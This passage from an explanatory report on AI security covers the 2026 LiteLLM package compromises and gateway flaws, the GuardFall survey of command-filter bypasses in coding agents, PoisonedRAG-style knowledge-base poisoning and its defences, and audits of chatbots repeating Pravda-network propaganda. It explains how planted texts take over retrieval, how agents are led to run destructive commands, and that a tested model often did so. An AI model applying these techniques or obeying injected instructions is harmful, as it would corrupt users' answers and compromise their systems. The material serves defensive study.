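LiteLLM's notice says the packages were live for "about 40 minutes". FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and says PyPI quarantined the packages at 11:25. But PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine.

PyPI's figure is almost certainly right. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) includes the engineer's timeline, which shows that he downloaded a fresh copy of the malicious package from PyPI at 11:58 and emailed PyPI's security team in the same minute. PyPI says it received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Counting from 10:39, that is also 11:58, and the quarantine then came at about 13:11.

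The difference matters to anyone checking whether they were affected. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in the first 46 minutes, and PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period, so roughly 60% of the downloads came after the packages had reportedly been removed. However, LiteLLM told users in its notice to check any installation made up to 16:00 UTC.

A download does not necessarily mean a victim, since automated systems may install the same package many times a day and version 1.82.7 often never ran. Exposure was still wide, because many developers install the newest version of a package, and PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were done this way. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depended directly on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions.

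Companies that ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the software and its dependencies, were not affected because the image used pinned dependencies. Mercor, an AI recruiting company, confirmed a security incident tied to the compromise. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) describes it as the first organisation to publicly acknowledge being a victim of the wider campaign. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor had not responded to questions about that claim when The Record published *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM*.

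LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused releases and hired Google's Mandiant unit to investigate. It also audited its releases back to 1.78.0 and found no malicious code. On 30 March it released version 1.83.0 from a new build system with separate environments for each stage. It adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which accepts uploads from a named build process using credentials that expire quickly. FutureSearch had argued that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the attack, since a stolen long-lived password would have been useless.

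### The second compromise, in October

In October the attackers took over the build process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM published a file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company removed the file quickly and marked the key for revocation, but never revoked it.

On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter that system and found a token that gave full control of LiteLLM's GitHub account, where the company keeps its code. The agents needed a token to propose code changes, but this one belonged to the account's owner and had no restrictions. The attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens and redirect the release process to malicious code.

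A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week the company had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers trigger and approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens. Wang concedes that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule anyway.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
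| Way in | Compromised scanner in the build process | Published key that nobody revoked |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Official Docker images | Unaffected | Malicious for about 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Downloads | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |

The October attack reached the gateway's own users more directly because the official Docker images were malicious this time. Cornelißen reports that the malware took provider keys from the gateway's database. LiteLLM's official process had also signed the release, so the signature correctly showed where the software came from but could not reveal the malicious code.

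Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach. Criminals use such accounts to run AI services at the victim's expense. When Martin reported, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from the October release. Australian police have charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack, but the October attacker had not been identified.

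A "dependency cooldown", which PyPI recommends, would have protected most users on both occasions. With a cooldown, the installer ignores any version less than, say, three days old, and PyPI or LiteLLM removed all three malicious versions within hours.

### Flaws in the gateway itself

Waiting three days is risky when the new version repairs a serious flaw, so PyPI advises letting security updates skip the cooldown. In April, for example, LiteLLM disclosed that its gateway inserted the key supplied by a caller directly into a database query, a SQL injection flaw that parameterised queries prevent. Someone with no account could use it to reach the gateway's database. *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (ThaiCERT, 2026) relays a finding by the security company Sysdig that attacks began within about 36 hours of disclosure. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026)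 reports that CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited.

OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) lists the flaw in every version from 1.81.16 up to, but not including, 1.83.7. That range covers several releases that LiteLLM had verified as free of malware after the March attack, as well as the new 1.83.0. Dholakia and Jaff had written in March that, on the evidence so far, nobody could attack the gateway without logging in, which turned out to be wrong.

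Shriki scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. Someone who got in could run code on the server through the feature that lets administrators write their own guardrails. The feature has to run code to be useful, but it ran that code with full control of the machine. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reported two more serious flaws on 15 October, though neither appears in Wang's account of the compromise six days later.

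### GuardFall: command filters in open-source agents

Many coding agents can run commands on the user's computer through a shell, a program that carries out typed commands. Some developers put a rule-based filter in front of the shell to compare each command with a list of dangerous patterns. The filter needs no training and always gives the same result for the same command. But the shell rewrites commands by its own rules before running them. This creates another parser differential, in which the filter may approve one text while the shell runs a different one.

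In June 2026 the security company Adversa AI published *GuardFall*, a survey of this weakness in eleven popular open-source agents. *GuardFall* reports that ten of them could be made to run a destructive command, though only five of those ten had a filter to defeat. The researchers tested each filter's own code, then ran live attacks in which the agent read material an attacker had written.

| Protection | Agents | Result |
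|---|---|---|
| Filter on the raw text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Nearly all test commands got through |
| Filter that first splits the command into parts | Cline (optional), Roo-Code | 2 of 13 and 4 of 18 got through |
| User approves commands, no filter | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once approval is automatic |
| Sandbox | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Protected until the user turns the sandbox off |
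| Filter that follows the shell's rules | Continue | 0 of 21 got through |

Longer lists of forbidden patterns did not help the first group. Hermes had 30 patterns and still failed every kind of test, because the dangerous command took its final form only after the check.

Continue resisted the attacks because its filter analyzes much of what the shell will do before letting a command run. It splits the command into parts as the shell would and checks any commands nested inside others. When it can't determine what will run, it asks the user. It also blocks a fixed list of destructive commands regardless of the user's settings. Adversa AI acknowledges that some gaps remain, but in live tests with default settings, Continue either blocked each of the 24 attacks or asked the user first.

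In Continue's automatic mode, 18 of the 24 attacks ran or would have run, because the software treats "ask the user" as permission when there is nobody to ask. The six attacks it stopped used commands it always refuses. Refusing commands that need approval would be safer, but the filter also flags many ordinary commands for approval, so unattended jobs would often stop. Frequent approval requests also encourage users to turn on automatic mode.

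The survey's findings apply only under two conditions. First, the model has to issue the harmful command. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used in all the live tests, refused direct requests but often complied when the command looked like a routine part of the project. Second, the agent has to run commands without asking, or outside its sandbox. Adversa AI notes that automated build systems commonly work this way. The company sells AI security services, and the word "universal" in the survey's title is too broad for results from eleven agents, but others can use the published tests to check the individual findings.

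Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) describes related weaknesses in three other agents. It recommends using sandboxes and keeping a command separate from its arguments.

### A deceived filter and a compromised gateway

When an attacker gets a harmful command past a filter, the filter still works for other requests. A sandbox or ordinary access control can stop the damage, and the log should record what happened. The developer can then fix the filter without replacing every password in the company.

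Someone who controls the gateway can read requests, change answers and switch off the filter. In June 2026, Antipov reported in *Худший кошмар параноика стал реальностью* a LiteLLM flaw that let an attacker replace a model's answers with foreign code. A coding agent would have no easy way to detect the substitution. The gateway's logs may also be false, so a company needs to send copies to a system that the gateway cannot alter.

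Removing the malicious software does not end the incident, because stolen keys work from anywhere. Datadog advises treating every credential the affected machine could reach as exposed, and first replacing those that can publish software or create infrastructure. Short-lived keys and spending limits set at the provider reduce what a thief can do before the keys are replaced.

Companies can also restrict where the gateway sends data. A gateway needs to contact only its model providers and a few other services, so a strict network allowlist is more practical for it than for an employee's laptop. In both LiteLLM attacks, the malware sent stolen data to lookalike domains that such a list would have blocked. EchoLeak and SearchLeak show that an allowed service may still forward data to an attacker.

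## PoisonedRAG: planted documents in a knowledge base, and the defences tried since

An attacker who can't break into a company's gateway may still be able to poison the wiki that its assistant answers from. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) changed more than 90% of the answers they targeted by planting five texts per question in collections of millions of texts.

### How retrieval chooses passages

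Before anyone asks a question, the software splits each document into passages. For a test on Wikipedia, Zou and colleagues split every article into 100-word passages, about 21 million in total. A model called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The encoder is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector as well, and the software scores each passage by how well its vector matches. A common score is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results:

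q · p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. A question with the vector (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.02 against a passage at (0.9, 0.5), and 0.62 against one at (0.1, 0.9). The software takes the k passages with the highest scores, often five, and puts only those into the model's input, along with the question.

Many systems use cosine similarity instead, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors. The choice can affect security, because without this division a passage can score highly just by having a long vector. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that an attack called Phantom succeeded on 97% of questions under the dot product but on none under cosine similarity. PoisonedRAG works about equally well with either.

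### What a planted text has to do

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for a successful attack. The planted text must rank among the top k passages for the target question (the retrieval condition), and it must lead a model that reads it to give the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

Their comparison with other attacks shows that neither condition is enough alone. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with passages from Wikipedia, the search always retrieved one kind of planted text, but that text supported no particular answer, and only 3% of the attacks using it succeeded. Texts from an adapted jailbreak method never reached the top five results, and 2% of those attacks succeeded. Plain false statements filled about half of the top five places and succeeded 69% of the time.

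For the main test, the researchers chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three question sets and picked a false answer for each. They then planted five texts per question. The simulated attacker could not read the collection, query the model or examine the retriever. These are the results with Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model:

| Question set | Passages in the collection | Share of the top five that was planted | Attack success rate |
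|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 96% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 100% | 99% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89% | 91% |

Without the attack, the system answered 70% to 83% of these questions correctly. The attack's success rate ranged from 88% to 99% across eight answering models.

Five planted texts can be enough in a collection of millions because the model reads only the five top-ranked passages. The planted texts took nearly all of those places, which left the model little or no true evidence against them. A model that follows its instructions and answers from the supplied passages will then give the false answer. A larger collection helps only if it has more good passages on the same question. On the 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

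Ordinary use would rarely reveal the attack. When the researchers asked 1,000 other questions, the planted texts affected retrieval for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers.

PoisonedRAG also tested some simple defences. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. Deleting exact duplicates made no difference, because no two planted texts were the same. A filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, could not separate the planted texts from ordinary prose. Retrieving 50 passages instead of five, so that at most a tenth were planted, reduced the attack's success rate on HotpotQA to 41%, but gave the model ten times as much text to process for every question.

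### How realistic the attack is

The attacker has to choose the target questions in advance. This limits someone who wants to influence everything an assistant says, but not someone who wants staff to pay a supplier's invoices into the wrong account and can guess what they will ask. Rewording the question cut success by only 6 to 12 percentage points, so the exact wording matters little. Long conversations seem harder to attack, since Zhang and colleagues found lower success rates when the system rewrote each question using the earlier dialogue.

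*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 64 studies of attacks and 56 of defences. Of the attack studies, 31 cover attacks on questions or records the attacker does not know beforehand, but only two of the defence studies address that situation.

Planting five texts per question also increases the risk that someone will notice. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than existing attacks. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues also report success with a single poisoned document. They criticise earlier attacks for needing several documents or working only on simple questions.

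Write access is a bigger obstacle. Anyone can edit Wikipedia or publish a web page, but an outsider needs a stolen account, a careless import process or help from an employee to change a company's private collection. An insider may have a simpler method than PoisonedRAG, which only adds texts. If only one wiki page states the parental leave allowance, an insider who can edit that page can replace the true figure with a false one.

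### What more true evidence changes

PoisonedRAG's question sets give the attacker another advantage. For most of the target questions that Zhang and colleagues examined in Natural Questions, only one of the top five retrieved passages supported the right answer. To see how much this mattered, they tested 13 attacks and seven defences on five question sets and on two expanded versions of each. For each target question, one expanded version had five extra passages supporting the right answer and the other had 30.

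| Natural Questions collection | PoisonedRAG success | Correct answers under PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 27% | 88% |
| 5 true passages added per question | 11% | 65% | 50% |
| 30 true passages added per question | 3% | 89% | 20% |

CorruptRAG, shown here in its stronger version, comes from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. PoisonedRAG starts at 62% rather than 97% mainly because the benchmark used different language models. The rate rose to 84% when the researchers gave the attacker a stronger model.

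The added passages work by pushing planted texts out of the top five. CorruptRAG is less affected because each of its texts influences the model more. Even with 30 true passages added, it succeeded on 44% of the MS MARCO questions.

These figures favour the defender, because the researchers knew which questions were under attack. They had a language model write supporting passages for those questions and worded them to rank highly. A real operator doesn't know the targets and would have to cover every question. Natural Questions has 91,535 questions, so adding 30 passages for each would add about 2.7 million texts and double the size of the collection.

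A more practical approach is to state the few facts an attacker would most want to change, such as bank details, in several places that different people maintain. The drawback is that when one of these facts changes, someone has to update every copy, or the system will retrieve the outdated copies instead of the correct one.

Zhang and colleagues also tested PoisonedRAG on ten answering models from 2024 and 2025, and its success rate ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 76% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models have replaced all of these and may be better at detecting claims that conflict with general knowledge. But a company's leave allowance would not be in any model's training data, so a planted figure for it would be just as hard to detect.

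### Filtering suspicious passages

One kind of defence tries to remove planted texts after the search and before the model reads them. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, observe that a text written to match one question and promote one answer tends to use the words of both unusually often. Their filter, FilterRAG, has a small language model draft an answer from each passage separately. It then calculates

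density = (occurrences of words that match the question or the draft answer) / (number of different words in the passage)

and discards any passage with a density of 0.2 or more. If a passage has 50 different words and 15 occurrences of matching ones, its density is 0.3 and the filter removes it. With five occurrences the density is 0.1 and the passage stays.

With GPT-4 answering questions from MS MARCO, FilterRAG reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 82% to 9%. The attacker's answer appeared in 5% of responses even when the collection was clean, so little of the attack's effect remained. Accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 85.1% for the clean collection. With the filter's threshold set at 0.1, attack success fell to 5%, but accuracy dropped to 62% because the filter also removed many genuine passages. At 0.3, attack success rose to 20%. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, combines density with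 other measures in a small trained classifier. It did slightly better, with 6% attack success and 84.9% accuracy.

In Edemacu and colleagues' best case, the gap between FilterRAG and an unattacked system is 0.2%. They conclude that this is the maximum gap, but on Natural Questions with GPT-3.5, FilterRAG's accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower than with a clean collection.

The test was also easier for the filter than a real attack. The researchers arranged for each question to retrieve two planted and two clean passages, then passed two of the four to the model, so a perfect filter always had enough clean passages left. In the original PoisonedRAG experiments, planted texts usually took all the top places, and a filter that removed them could have left the model with no passages at all. The researchers tested no other attack and did not try texts written to stay below the threshold. A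 genuine FAQ page, which repeats each question and then answers it, might also have a high density.

*Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) presents CEG-RAG, a defence that uses a reranker's activations to detect a poisoned set of passages and locate the suspicious ones. Many systems already pass retrieved passages to a reranker, a model that reads the question and a passage together to judge relevance more accurately than vectors can. CEG-RAG replaces the suspicious passages so that the language model still gets the same amount of text. It detected more than 85% of poisoned sets with very few false alarms, and reduced attack success by 88.74% on average. If that is a relative reduction, a success rate of 90% would fall to about 10%.

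That result also comes from a single poisoning attack. Like the guard classifiers, a detector trained on one style of planted text may do much worse on others. Xu and colleagues see this as a general weakness of filters, which tend to rely on planted texts looking abnormal, while newer attacks use fluent texts that fit the collection. The page with the edited leave allowance is an extreme case, because it differs from the genuine page by a single number.

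Strict filters can also discard harmless passages. The most effective defence in the benchmark, TrustRAG, removes suspicious groups of passages and then lets the model use its own knowledge as well. It cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 62% to 5%. But on HotpotQA, a system using TrustRAG answered only 60% of questions correctly under attack, compared with 92% for an undefended system that was not under attack. Zhang and colleagues found that TrustRAG often discarded all the retrieved passages, even when all were harmless.

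### Answering from each passage separately

Another approach is to assume that some planted passages will reach the model and limit how much each one can affect the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents one such defence, RobustRAG. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and the software combines the answers, using a vote for multiple-choice questions.

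Suppose the search returns ten passages. Seven support answer A, two support B, and one is irrelevant, so the model abstains on it. A wins 7 to 2. If an attacker changes two of the passages supporting A so that they favour B, A still wins 5 to 4, but changing a third makes B win 5 to 4.

The general rule counts only the votes from untouched passages. If c passages are corrupt, A is certain to win when

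votes for A − votes for B > c

If two of the passages supporting A are corrupted, the untouched passages favour A by 5 to 2, and this lead of three is greater than the number of corrupted passages. If three are corrupted, the lead shrinks to two (4 to 2), which is too small.

The guarantee assumes that at most c of the retrieved passages are corrupt and that each can influence only its own vote. Under these assumptions, it holds whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the question. It no longer applies if more than c passages are corrupt, and if all of the top five are planted, as in PoisonedRAG, every vote comes from a corrupt passage. FilterRAG and CEG-RAG have no comparable guarantee, since their results apply only to the attacks their developers tried.

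Written answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG can instead extract keywords from each answer and count how many answers contain each keyword. It then asks the model for a final answer based only on the keywords that appear in enough of the answers.

Xiang and colleagues mostly tested one corrupt passage among ten. With the small model Mistral-7B, they certified that RobustRAG would correctly answer at least 71% of multiple-choice questions about recent news under any possible attack. When such questions required short written answers, the certified minimum was 38%, compared with 71% answered correctly without an attack. Against PoisonedRAG, RobustRAG reduced the attack's success rate on the written questions from 80% to 15%. It took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

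In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, where planted texts filled most of the top five retrieved passages, RobustRAG only cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 31%, and 43% of the answers were correct. The attack was well outside the limit of RobustRAG's guarantee, so this result doesn't contradict it. The operator of a running system can't tell whether an attack is within the limit, because that requires knowing which passages are corrupt.

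Voting also gives more weight to sources that supply more passages. An employee who writes three pages gets three votes, and a mistaken press release that six sites have copied gets six. The company could give each source one vote, but it would first need a reliable record of where each passage came from.

Voting also fails on questions that no single passage can answer. For example, an employee in Leeds asks who approves her leave. One page says that office managers approve leave, and another names the manager of the Leeds office. A model that reads either page alone can't answer her. Xiang and colleagues did not test such questions. Their method can put several passages in each group, but then one planted text spoils the whole group's vote. Ten passages in groups of up to three make only four groups, so that is a quarter of the votes.

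### Poisoning graph-based retrieval

Graph-based retrieval, often called GraphRAG, is designed for questions whose answers combine facts from several places. A language model reads the documents in advance and extracts entities, such as people and offices, and the relations between them. The software stores these as a network, or graph. To answer the question about leave, it can follow a link from the Leeds office to its manager.

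This structure gives some protection against older attacks. *KEPo* (2026) reports that texts planted by conventional methods tend to form isolated clusters with few links to the rest of the graph, so they rank low in searches. It also presents an attack designed for graphs that overcomes this protection.

Building the graph also gives attackers a new target. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a thesis on one such system, describes earlier work in which changing a few words in the source text altered the graph enough to make later answers wrong. A false relation can affect the answer to every question whose path through the graph crosses it. If the graph names the wrong manager for Leeds, the assistant may give wrong answers about leave, expenses and sick notes.

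The thesis also cites a finding that the search retrieved false relations for most of the attacked questions, but the model included them in only about half of those answers. Researchers have tested each graph attack on a different system with a different measure of success, so it is not yet clear whether a graph is easier or harder to poison than an ordinary collection of passages.

Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha (2026), in *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG*, propose a check that splits a question into ordered steps and looks for inconsistencies at each one. It removes suspect entities and relations, then adds only the evidence needed to complete the path. In their tests on multi-step questions, the check recovered a large fraction of the lost performance. It probably works less well on a false fact that nothing else in the collection contradicts.

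### Signed provenance

Filters and votes judge a passage by its content. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) proposes checking a document's source before it enters the collection, as careful developers do with software packages. The publisher attaches a digital signature that covers a hash of the text, the source's name and the date. If anyone changes the text afterwards, the hash no longer matches and the system rejects the document.

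The system also gives each source a trust value, from 1.0 for published law to 0.3 for public comments and 0.1 for unsigned material. In its simplest form, the search then ranks passages by

score = similarity × trust

A public comment with a similarity of 0.9 and a trust value of 0.3 scores 0.27, while an official agency page with a similarity of 0.7 and a trust value of 0.8 scores 0.56. The agency page ranks higher even though the comment matches the question more closely.

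Patil tested the design on 500 passages with 63 attack documents. Signatures alone stopped all unsigned and forged documents. They had no effect on attacks by insiders with valid keys, who succeeded in 8% of cases, or in 11% when they knew the defence and adapted to it. LiteLLM's malicious October release also carried a valid signature.

To catch insiders, RAGShield compares each new document with the authoritative ones already in the collection. It flags a new document whose vector is similar, but not nearly identical, to that of an authoritative document, and doesn't compare the claims themselves. With this check added, none of the attacks that used new documents succeeded. However, a genuine change of policy could be flagged too, so someone would have to review flagged documents by hand. The check also depends on the existing collection being clean. When 5% of it was poisoned, 5.7% of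 attacks succeeded.

The evidence for RAGShield is thin so far. Patil simulated the signatures and the competing defences, and even with no defence only 8% to 13% of the attacks worked, far fewer than in the PoisonedRAG experiments. A real deployment would also have many old documents that nobody ever signed. For this situation Patil gives an upper limit on the success of outside attackers. If a share p of the documents is signed,

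success with signatures ≤ (1 − p) × success without them

By this formula, signing 90% of the documents would remove at least 90% of the risk, which is hard to believe because the PoisonedRAG attack needed only five texts among millions. If the system still accepts new unsigned documents, a few of them may be enough, whatever share of the documents is signed. If it refuses them all, outsiders can't add anything, and the remaining risk comes from false documents that were already there.

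### Write permissions

PoisonedRAG can't work unless the attacker can add or change a document, but few studies look at how to prevent this. Xu and colleagues count 42 studies of attacks that plant material before retrieval, but only four of defences that mainly protect the knowledge base itself.

The company has to control who can write the pages its assistant uses, as well as who can read them. It can leave most of the wiki open to everyone and let the assistant answer questions about pay, leave and bank details only from pages that a few named people can edit. A second person can approve each change before it enters the search index. These controls require no machine learning and work equally well against fluent planted texts, single-number edits and false relations in a graph. They slow down corrections, and they don't stop two dishonest employees or someone who has stolen an approver's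 account.

Edits need the same control as new documents. In Patil's tests, insiders who replaced the text of an existing document succeeded 17.5% of the time, because RAGShield had checked the document only when it first came in. Patil suggests storing a hash of each approved version so that the system can detect any later change and keep the new text out of the index until someone reviews it.

Some collections have to accept text from strangers. A support assistant needs customers' messages, and EchoLeak showed that anyone who knows an inbox's address can add text to it. The operator can restrict which questions such text may help answer. RAGShield sets a minimum trust value for each subject: 0.8 for legal and medical questions, 0.6 for financial ones and 0.3 for procedures. A customer's message could then help the assistant explain how to return a product, but not which bank account to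 pay.

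## Poisoning found in use: planted web pages and planted memories

A chatbot that searches the web relies on pages that anyone can publish, whereas a company can decide who edits the wiki its assistant answers from. Many assistants also save facts about each user, and outsiders have tried to add their own entries. Researchers disagree about how often planted web pages change a chatbot's answers. Microsoft found companies trying to plant memories but did not measure whether the attempts worked.

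### The Pravda network and NewsGuard's audit

Pravda is a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming. Developers might collect the articles as training data, or a chatbot might retrieve them as grounding data when it searches the web for an answer.

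NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. According to the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles directly, and NewsGuard tested 15 claims in three styles of prompt, which makes 450 answers in total. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reported that about 151 answers repeated the false claim, 217 identified it as disinformation and 82 were inconclusive.

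The citations show that some chatbots retrieved Pravda pages. But Pravda may not have caused all 151 false answers, because the network copies its claims from other sites, where a chatbot could also have found them.

### A later study with far fewer false answers

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, October 2025) reported a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 the same 13 questions, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern, and collected 416 answers.

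Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three covered broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five matched narrow claims found only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Each prompt asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources.

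Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four did both. Most of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting the claim expressed doubt about it, but ten presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports" and only one identified Pravda as a source of disinformation.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover, so a search returns whatever exists, including propaganda. None of the 96 answers to the broad questions cited Pravda, but 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 of the 160 answers to the narrow questions did.

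### Why the two results differ

The choice of questions explains at most part of the gap. Even if all 21 false answers had come from the 160 answers to NewsGuard's own questions, the rate would have been 13%, well below 33%.

The choice of chatbots probably matters too. If the four in the later study had repeated false claims 13% of the time in NewsGuard's test, the other six would have had to repeat them about 47% of the time to produce the overall result. Chatbots can differ that much. The Decoder reports that in a NewsGuard audit from August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of answers, Gemini in about 17% and Perplexity in almost half.

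Prompt wording is another likely cause. A prompt that asks for a yes or no with sources encourages the chatbot to check the claim, unlike one that assumes the claim is true. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters and for not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules. They also say NewsGuard confused answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. The published breakdown doesn't support this, since it counts debunked claims separately. But without the full prompts, nobody can tell how much each difference contributed.

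The later study also provides less evidence than its 416 answers suggest. It tested 52 pairings of a chatbot with a question, eight times each, and a chatbot usually gave the same verdict every time. All 34 Pravda citations came from five of those pairings, four of them involving Copilot. This is enough to show that data voids can lead a chatbot to cite Pravda, but too little to estimate how often they do.

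Data voids also explain the citations better than they explain the false answers. Seventeen of the 21 false answers did not cite Pravda, including 14 from Gemini, which never cited it. Those 17 answers could have come from other websites or from training data, or the models could have invented them. Alyukov and colleagues think invention is less likely, because several chatbots made the same mistakes on the same questions and none produced made-up links.

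Sadeghi (2025), NewsGuard's own editor, agrees in *AI and Data Voids* that chatbots handle heavily covered events well but are weak where reliable sources are scarce. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, every chatbot except China's DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. But several repeated a story about a Danish pilot, "Jepp Hansen", supposedly killed in a Russian strike on Ukraine. The Danish military denied the story, but there was little else online about a pilot of that name. Testers at the Times of London and a Nordic research group found chatbots especially likely to cite Pravda in languages with few reliable pages, such as Finnish and Gaelic.

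The remaining dispute is about whether the Pravda network is deliberately manipulating chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations on every kind of question, not only obscure ones. That is a fair test of whether the network has changed the models' training, but a poor test of poisoned search results, because planted pages should work best where few true pages compete with them, as the experiments with PoisonedRAG showed. Their stronger argument is that Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not other media cover the subject, while someone trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics. This suggests that Pravda fills many voids by accident, though users get the same false answer whether or not it was intended.

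The chatbots' answers also change as news coverage of a claim changes. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal retest that November, in which ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of NewsGuard's claims and linked to fact-checkers. By then the claims had been in the news for months, so they were no longer data voids.

### Audits since then

| Audit | Chatbots | Test | Result |
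|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 15 Pravda claims, three prompt styles | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 13 questions, eight times each | 5% supported the claim |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 | False claims in the news | 35% repeated the claim |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 | 10 false claims in the news | More than 28% repeated the claim |
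| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 6 | 15 claims, two questions each | About 25% failed to debunk the claim fully |

The figures don't form a trend, because the claims, chatbots and scoring changed. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the 35% of answers that were false in August 2025 with 18% a year earlier. Over that year, the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero as they gained web search, so correct answers also rose, from about 51% to 65%. Among the questions they did answer, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, well short of doubling. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives the January figure.

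The most informative recent audit is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (July 2026). NPR, a US broadcaster, and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false claims that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They asked one neutral question about each claim and one that assumed it was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots rejected that premise.

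Overall, the chatbots fully debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. The rest of the answers included muddled ones as well as plainly false ones. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that never published it, then warned in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

NPR also found that the chatbots left a false claim wholly unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did, even though the standard for search was generous. A results page passed if it had even one relevant link that didn't simply repeat the claim, whether or not a user would have opened it. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Bing no longer produces a summary for the failed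 queries that NPR sent to Microsoft.

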